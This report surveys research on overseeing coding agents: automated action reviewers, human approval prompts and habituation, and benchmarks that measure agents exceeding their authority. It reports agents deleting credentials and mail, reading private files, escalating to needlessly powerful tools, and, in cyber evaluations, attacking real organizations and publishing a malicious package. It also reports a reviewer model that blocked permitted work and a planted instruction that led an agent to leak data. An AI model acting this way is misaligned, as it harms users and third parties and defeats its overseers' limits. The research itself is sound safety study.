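The reviewer can block the developer's force-push only if it recognizes that the command is dangerous and that the developer did not agree to it. The danger is fairly easy to recognize because the command includes the force option. Consent is harder to judge because a long conversation nearly always contains something that resembles it. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were errors about consent, as in the earlier "clean up the PR" example. The reviewer could also treat one approval as covering a later, similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

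Some of this difficulty comes from requests that don't specify what the agent may do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the models that review actions in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on software-operations tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files it may delete. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files. The three models approved between 54% and 93% of the actions outside the permitted scope.

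These rates are much worse than 17%, but the test was also harsher. In 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions, the agent broke a rule that did not appear in the request or in any tool's output. No reviewer could have known such a rule, though a cautious reviewer might have guessed that deleting a stranger's files was wrong.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions for review. The share of unauthorized actions that the reviewers approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Wrongful blocks also fell, from 10–42% to 2–3%. These results are close to a best case, because the added sentences stated the same rules that the benchmark used for scoring. When the agents repeated the full tasks with those sentences included, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

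Using a stronger reviewing model helped much less. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer every time the slower review called it, and Claude Code blocks the action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Ten thousand actions

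The error rates don't show how many mistakes an owner should expect, because that also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. With Anthropic's rates for ordinary and overeager actions:

harmless actions blocked = 9,950 × 0.004 ≈ 40

dangerous actions let through = 50 × 0.17 = 8.5

Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer blocks about 40 harmless ones and 41 or 42 dangerous ones, so roughly half of its blocks are mistakes. It also lets through 8 or 9 dangerous actions, or from 5 to 15 if the true miss rate is between 9% and 30%. If only 5 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would still block about 40 harmless ones but only about four dangerous ones. Nine in ten blocks would then be mistakes, even though the reviewer's error rates were the same.

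By the same arithmetic, with 50 dangerous actions, the fast filter alone would block about 846 harmless actions and let through about three dangerous ones. Adding the slower step prevents about 806 of those mistaken blocks but lets through about five more dangerous actions, which is about 155 mistaken blocks prevented for each additional miss. If each mistaken block wastes one minute, the slower step is worthwhile only if the average missed dangerous action does less harm than losing about two and a half hours. The harm ranges from far less than that for a deleted scratch file to far more for a deleted customer database. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

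A mistaken block usually does little harm because the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach, not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the first version of auto mode stopped the agent and asked the user, or ended the session if no user was present. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most plans, after a study that compared it with human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes a new category of actions that the automated reviewer must never approve, even at the user's request.

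### What each layer costs

The layers differ in how much effort they require from the owner, how long they delay the agent, and how much useful work they prevent.

| Layer | Set-up | Delay | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Choosing tools for each kind of job | None | Any task that needs a missing tool |
| Stored rules | Writing patterns and keeping them current | Negligible | Usually small, if the patterns fit the work |
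| Reviewing model | Little at first; later, naming trusted servers | A few seconds per review | Occasional mistaken blocks |
| Sandbox | Configuring files and network for each project | Under a second per command | Large when a task needs something outside |
| Credentials | Creating an identity and narrow roles for the agent | Almost none | Any task that needs a wider role |

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much individual mechanisms reduce usefulness by switching them on and off in six coding agents, all running the same model. The tasks mixed legitimate work with malicious material, and the researchers measured the share of legitimate requirements each agent met. Read-only mode reduced this share by 34.0 percentage points and network isolation by 24.5. A list of permitted commands reduced it by only 1.5 points, and a list of forbidden commands raised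 it by 5.2, partly because blocking a harmful step could also protect the work the user requested. The researchers used different tasks for different mechanisms, so small differences between these figures mean little.

With the network closed, the agents met 162 fewer requirements, and 161 of those needed a network connection. An owner can avoid most of this loss by opening the connections a task needs, but somebody has to identify them first.

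Strict limits can also make an agent less efficient at tasks it can still complete. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of the machine and then under restrictions like those at a large company. The agents lost administrator rights, could reach only certain servers, and could write only to a small part of the disk. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible. On the others, agents that hit a restriction seldom gave up early, and the additional failures came mostly from agents that ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution.

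A sandbox can also save time. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use, because users no longer had to approve actions that could not affect anything outside the sandbox. But Anthropic says sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured.

The reviewing model adds the most delay. According to Surapani and colleagues, a simple check against a fixed table of rules takes microseconds. In the tests of Caper, the reviewing model took a median of 3.2 seconds per approval and cost about $0.019 per task, while the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command. At 3.2 seconds each, reviewing all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot would take almost nine hours, and reviewing only the 720 that went beyond the sandbox would take 38 minutes.

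## Human approval of individual actions

When stored rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, many agents ask the user. An approval prompt shows one proposed action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it, which puts the agent at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that often the only alternative to these prompts was a reviewing model that users had little or no control over.

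### What the user has to judge

To judge an approval request well, the user has to know what the action will do and whether it falls within what they authorized. The prompt may not show either. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py", a routine command for installing a program, also approves whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports involved both).

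Even a full description of an action can omit information the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows that tool and that recipient, and the file name looks normal, but the agent already broke the user's restriction when it built the file.

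The researchers had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
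| The same facts, organized around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the added information. The last two displays differ only in layout, and after adjustment the gap between them could range from 19.7 points in favor of the new layout to 3.8 points against it. The better displays also took twice as long to read as the short description, and at 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes.

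### Habituation

People also respond less to something they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. Security researchers were studying it long before agents began asking for permission. In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same dialog repeatedly, then changed its text, and only 14% noticed at once. In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

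Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students who installed phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos. The students saw fewer than five permission requests a day, yet the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

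People seem to habituate to warnings even when they know that they are warnings. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at warnings and ordinary software screenshots. Responses in visual and attention areas kept falling over six showings, at broadly similar rates for warnings and screenshots. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings people have never seen, so a user may be partly habituated before an agent makes its first request.

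Coding agents can ask for permission many times an hour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own care in surveys, so the true figures are probably worse.

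### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured what people approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

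The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
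| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers were no better at catching the commands that auto mode missed. They refused about 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the commands it caught.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with habituation, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Habituation within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. Some may not have understood it. The testers also had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs,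 and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default, though its staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The experiment's omissions are a bigger problem. The 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode's score probably didn't come from blocking everything, though, since an earlier version seldom blocked ordinary actions. The experiment also used obviously dangerous commands, so it didn't test judgements about consent, where auto mode had been weakest and where users have the advantage of knowing what they agreed to.

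People did much better in an independent, preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

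Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved refusal, so participants had reason to expect bad requests. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a stream of technical prompts, which is closer to a programmer's normal work. The 13.6% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to every kind of approval. Refusals in Yan's study also varied by action. Four of the 34 participants refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 refused to let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

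Reducing the number of prompts didn't help Yan's participants. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions the assistant asked about. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the third, which blocked the least.

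### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone can't show that many users click by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one action in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of actions. Users who refuse 3% would then be refusing more actions than necessary, and they might still be approving most of the dangerous ones.

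Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, point out that plans are among the most informative things an agent can show, while most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Users are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they want, whereas to decide whether "python3 setup.py" is safe, they would have to read the script.

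Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have just remembered a requirement, so the 39% figure isn't the share of dangerous plans they catch. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because the agent hasn't started work. And a plan leaves out details that can matter a great deal, such as whose branches a cleanup will delete.

The figures suggest that people examine questions about the goal and the approach more closely than questions about individual commands. During planning, an agent could ask which environment it may work in and whose files it may delete. The answers would also give an automated reviewer a stated scope to check later actions against.

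Individual prompts also give users no way to reject an overall approach. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may want to block access only to that file, or may not want the agent to use the password at all. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users specify which they mean.

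### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

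These sessions involved users' own projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm, all of which the systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be

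63 / 1,000 = 6.3%

63 / 2,625 = 2.4%

although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates that would rule this out.

Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Session length may have had the opposite effect, because an agent that runs longer in auto mode has more opportunities to do harm in each session. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the lower rate.

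### Approving in advance or stepping in

If people approve most of what they see, an owner might do better to have someone watch the agent work than approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. New users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns, while experienced users, who approve more actions automatically, interrupt it in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as active monitoring. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 52.3% said they check the work at the end.

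Frequent interruption is weak evidence of good supervision. People interrupted Claude most often to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because they found it slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic also acknowledges that software development is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them.

Programmers often miss faults in an agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the available checks. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An obvious failure made them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had visibly failed, and only 1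 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between, though 11 cases are too few to put much weight on.

A programmer can usually still correct a hidden fault found a week later, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has read. Intervening also takes time, which operators of air defenses may not have. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting mail for minutes after the first order to stop. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and had lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, an engineer watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene.

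The case for prior approval is strongest where an action can't be undone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task, and relying on logs and later checks for low-risk steps. This would produce few prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. A model made that estimate by looking at one action at a time, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps.

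Asking less often may even stop more dangerous actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, and found that sending them everything can be less safe than sending them less. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough version of the calculation. Suppose that people refuse 17% of dangerous actions when prompts are rare and 5% when prompts are constant, and that the rare prompts cover a share s of all dangerous actions. Asking rarely then stops more of them if

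0.17 × s > 0.05, or s > 0.29.

Prompts limited to irreversible actions might well cover 29% of the serious danger. The 29% figure assumes that repetition caused the refusal rate's entire fall from 17% to 5%, but Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18. Even a 17% refusal rate would be a poor safeguard for irreversible actions.

Making an action reversible is often better than asking the user to approve it. An agent can move files to a recycle bin, save an email as a draft or do a dry run, which shows the effects of a command without carrying it out. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. These measures give users a second chance to notice a mistake, even if they don't read every prompt.

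Some actions will still need a person's approval beforehand. Anthropic's experiment gives little support to the company's advice that people should review high-stakes changes, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. But an engineer who knows the system and has set aside time to check one risky change is doing a different job from a tester clicking through a long series of routine prompts.

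## How often agents act beyond their authority

Nobody reviews most of what an agent does, so owners depend partly on the agent's own restraint. Researchers measure this restraint by giving agents tasks with a limit that nothing enforces, then counting how often the agents cross it. In two large sets of tests from 2026, agents overstepped in about one in five runs. Both sets focus on situations where agents are likely to overstep, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

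### Testing restraint

A test of whether an agent exceeds its authority must leave the forbidden action technically possible. In the notation used earlier, the action must lie in C ∩ X but outside A. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an email assistant will delete messages after a user asks only for suggestions. If the assistant's credentials don't allow deletion, it will delete nothing, and the test will show only that the credentials work.

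The assistant must also be able to finish the task without deleting anything. Otherwise the test measures whether an agent will accept failure to stay within its limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) tests this with 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by leaving the permitted scope. Each task comes in two versions. One states no scope and measures whether the agent can reach the goal, and the other adds a scope in plain language. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both capability (by 10 percentage points) and keeping to the scope (by 35.6 points).

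Harm needs its own score, because a test that looks only for damage would pass an agent that deleted nothing but junk.

AuthorizationBench, the benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, meets all three requirements. It also continues each run after the agent completes the task, because the agent may exceed its authority afterwards. The agent can contact a simulated user during the run, because asking is often the right thing to do.

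### AuthorizationBench

The researchers started from 44 reported cases of agents exceeding their instructions, collected from social media, news reports, legal documents and earlier research. For each case they wrote what they call a contract, which lists the instruction, the completion criteria and the forbidden actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. Sending the full export of show records, which includes guest lists and venue access codes, would exceed the instruction.

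They then made 242 more tasks by changing one feature of an existing task: its setting, its stakes, or the pressure on the agent to overstep. Most of the pressures are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applies, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Two of the 14 kinds of pressure are malicious and involve planted commands or forged approvals. Two reviewers checked 35 of the resulting 286 tasks, and one judged 94.3% of them well designed while the other judged 100% well designed.

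Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, which gives

286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

Another model then read each run and decided whether any of the listed forbidden actions had occurred. A person who labeled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with 97 of them. The out-of-authorization rate was

runs with at least one forbidden action / all runs = 19.2%.

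The share of runs in which an agent overstepped its authority ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Average rates differed more between models (15.4% to 23.7%) than between harnesses (18.1% to 19.7%). But the harness could matter for a particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

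Completing the task had little to do with staying in scope. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an overstep, almost exactly the overall rate. Some runs overstepped and still failed the task. In one, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps without answering.

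The researchers also compared runs under different conditions:

| Condition | Runs with an overstep |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Benign pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 23.5% |
| Malicious pressure (the same pairs) | 17.6% |
| Overstep would cause direct harm (91 matched pairs) | 17.9% |
| Overstep would cause no direct harm (the same pairs) | 20.8% |
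| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

More reasoning made no difference overall. Its effect on the rate in individual combinations of model and harness ranged from a 5.9-point fall to a 5.6-point rise, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Benign pressure caused more oversteps than malicious pressure in all four models. This may be because developers train models to distrust planted instructions, but a convenient shortcut doesn't look like an attack. Defenses against attackers will not stop an agent from overstepping when nobody is attacking it.

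The difference in oversteps between the harmful and harmless versions of the tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.12). If agents held back mainly to avoid doing damage, they should have overstepped clearly less in the harmful versions, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a significant drop. A test that scored only harm would have missed the 36.6% of oversteps that occurred in tasks without direct harm.

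Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped less often in those runs. This held for every model and harness, and the odds of an overstep were still 40% lower after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, because agents may ask more often when a task's limits are obvious. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, which real users don't do; Anthropic's hired testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Even if asking caused the whole difference and every agent always asked, the overall rate of oversteps would fall only from 19.2% to 14.0%.

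The benchmark counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so agents may have overstepped in ways it missed. Its runs also last no more than five minutes or 35 turns, so it can't show how well agents keep to their limits over a full day of work.

### Stated scope and choice of product

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to state the limits in the request. Its benchmark generator, OverEager-Gen, produces coding tasks that involve no attacker and can always be finished safely. In one example, a user asks for a folder of five files to be tidied. Two are trash, and one looks old but holds the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four coding agents in the example deleted the credentials.

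The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks, differing only in whether the request stated its scope. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped on none of the tasks when the scope was stated and on 17.1% when it was not. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% when the scope was stated and 15.8% when it was not.

Qu and colleagues conclude from this that a test whose prompt lists the limits no longer measures whether the agent can work them out, since the agent only has to follow them. The result is encouraging for owners, because a short statement prevented most of the oversteps. It is less certain how much such a statement would prevent elsewhere. The researchers selected the 76 tasks by hand, and when they varied four other features of the tasks at random in a larger set, removing the statement raised the overstep rate for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 by only 2.6 percentage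 points. Results from the 76 tasks were also noisy. Without the statement, Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped on 21.1% of them in one version of the test and on 6.6% in another.

The full benchmark has 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs. The rate of overstepping depended heavily on the product around the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of its runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. The researchers had turned off the permission checks, so these rates measure what the agents tried to do without the protection users normally have. Some of the rates are also a little too high. When people rechecked 50 runs, they disagreed with about a quarter of the oversteps that the scoring program had flagged, and all the disputed ones were in one category of task.

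A second benchmark, by several of the same researchers, gave the opposite result for OpenHands. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 tasks on each of 20 combinations of coding agent and model, and recorded oversteps in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. OpenHands had the highest average rate of the four agents, at 36.2%, and reached 42.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, scoring and some software settings, so it isn't clear which is the better guide to OpenHands, and neither is a sufficient basis on its own for choosing between products.

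SNARE's method is to search for tasks that make an agent overstep. It sorts tasks into 120 groups, by the type of overstep and by how the request expresses permission. After each batch of ten runs, it updates its estimate of every group's rate, which takes the form of a probability distribution:

Beta(1 + runs with an overstep, 1 + runs without one)

The distribution is wide for a group with few runs and narrows as results accumulate. SNARE draws a random value from each group's distribution and takes the next tasks from the groups with the highest draws. Groups with high rates get more runs, but a group that has hardly been tried still has a chance of being picked. Quotas for each type of overstep take up 360 of the 500 runs, leaving 140 for the groups whose rates look highest.

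SNARE also adds one or two small pressures to each task, and it counts any file the agent creates or deletes without being asked as an overstep, even if the user would have accepted the change. The rate did not rise as the program learned, so the added pressures and the broad definition may have raised it more than the search did. Qu and colleagues call their figure an elicitation rate and warn against reading it as the rate in normal use.

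### From test rates to ordinary use

AuthorizationBench's 19.2% and SNARE's 19.51% are close by coincidence, since they come from different tasks and definitions. Neither set of tasks is a sample of what people ask agents to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* overstates the risk when it says that a user who delegates five tasks should expect one overstep. That would follow only if the user's tasks resembled the benchmark's, which the researchers each built around a known way to overstep.

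Let w be the share of ordinary tasks that contain a temptation of the kind in the benchmark. Then

overall rate = w × (rate on tempting tasks) + (1 − w) × (rate on other tasks).

Suppose agents overstep on 19.2% of tempting tasks and never on the others. If 2% of tasks are tempting, the overall rate is

0.02 × 0.192 ≈ 0.4%,

or about one task in 260. If 20% are tempting, it is about one in 26. None of these benchmarks measures w, which also varies from one job to another. Cleaning up a shared folder offers more chances to overstep than summarizing a document. Even the lower figure would mean about 38 oversteps a day for a company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day.

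The benchmarks are more useful for comparisons. If a change to the prompt or the training halves the rate of unauthorized actions on the same tasks, it has probably improved the agent's behavior in similar situations, even if nobody knows how common those situations are.

### Needlessly powerful tools

An agent can also stay within its authority but use more of it than the job requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to update the manager listed for one employee. The agent could use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies the people affected, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks. If the owner has allowed both tools, neither choice exceeds the agent's authority, but a mistake in the database could do far more damage.

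*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures this choice. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which can do the job. The lower-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. The benchmark counts a scenario against the agent if it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

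Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in five scenarios, but did so in 13 after one modest tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The models seem to treat a temporary error as a reason to use a more powerful tool, when they only need to try again.

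General safety training did little to stop models from using needlessly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests appears to be a separate skill from carrying out good ones with no more power than they need.

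Training aimed at the second skill worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalized them for escalating to higher-privilege ones early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. But the training tasks followed the same design as the benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of work. Tu and Tu's training sharply reduced the use of excess authority on their own tasks, but on ToolPrivBench their model improved only when the prompt also told it to prefer low privilege.

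A cheaper remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran ToolPrivBench on eight models. They labeled every tool as "read", "write" or "administer" and gave it a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tried a written instruction to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. For Qwen3.5-397B, the model that the labels helped most, the results were:

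| What the model saw | Powerful tool before trying all modest ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved the benchmark's official measure, but they mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The model tried each modest tool once, got three errors, and then used a powerful one, although a second call to any of the modest tools would have worked. The instruction had a larger effect because it told the model to retry, and combining it with the labels worked best. Even with both, the model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so an owner who wants to prevent this should remove the tool.

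The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with each tool's typical response time, no model improved. In a smaller test, the labels kept most of their effect when random numbers replaced 30% of the costs.

Restraint can also reduce how much work an agent finishes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never escalated early, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each modest tool once, reported the errors and stopped. An owner would probably prefer that to an unnecessary write to the employee database, but would prefer a second attempt to either.

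### Incidents in 2026

The Summer Yue inbox incident, described earlier, is a typical everyday case. TechBriefly (2026) reported that OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails after weeks of good performance on the test inbox. AuthorizationBench includes tasks in which a large volume of material crowds out an early instruction, but its runs are too short to reproduce a failure that follows weeks of reliable service.

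The most serious incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, in which developers and evaluators turn off some of the safeguards in ordinary users' models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

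AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are not reliable estimates of either model's general behavior, because all the runs used one challenge and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need the instruction. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope, a situation ScopeBench creates on purpose. But the error doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

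Anthropic found similar behavior in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, including six in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. The company later found a fourth incident in a set of runs that its first search had missed. In all four, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious impact when it got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic was most concerned by the behavior of Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

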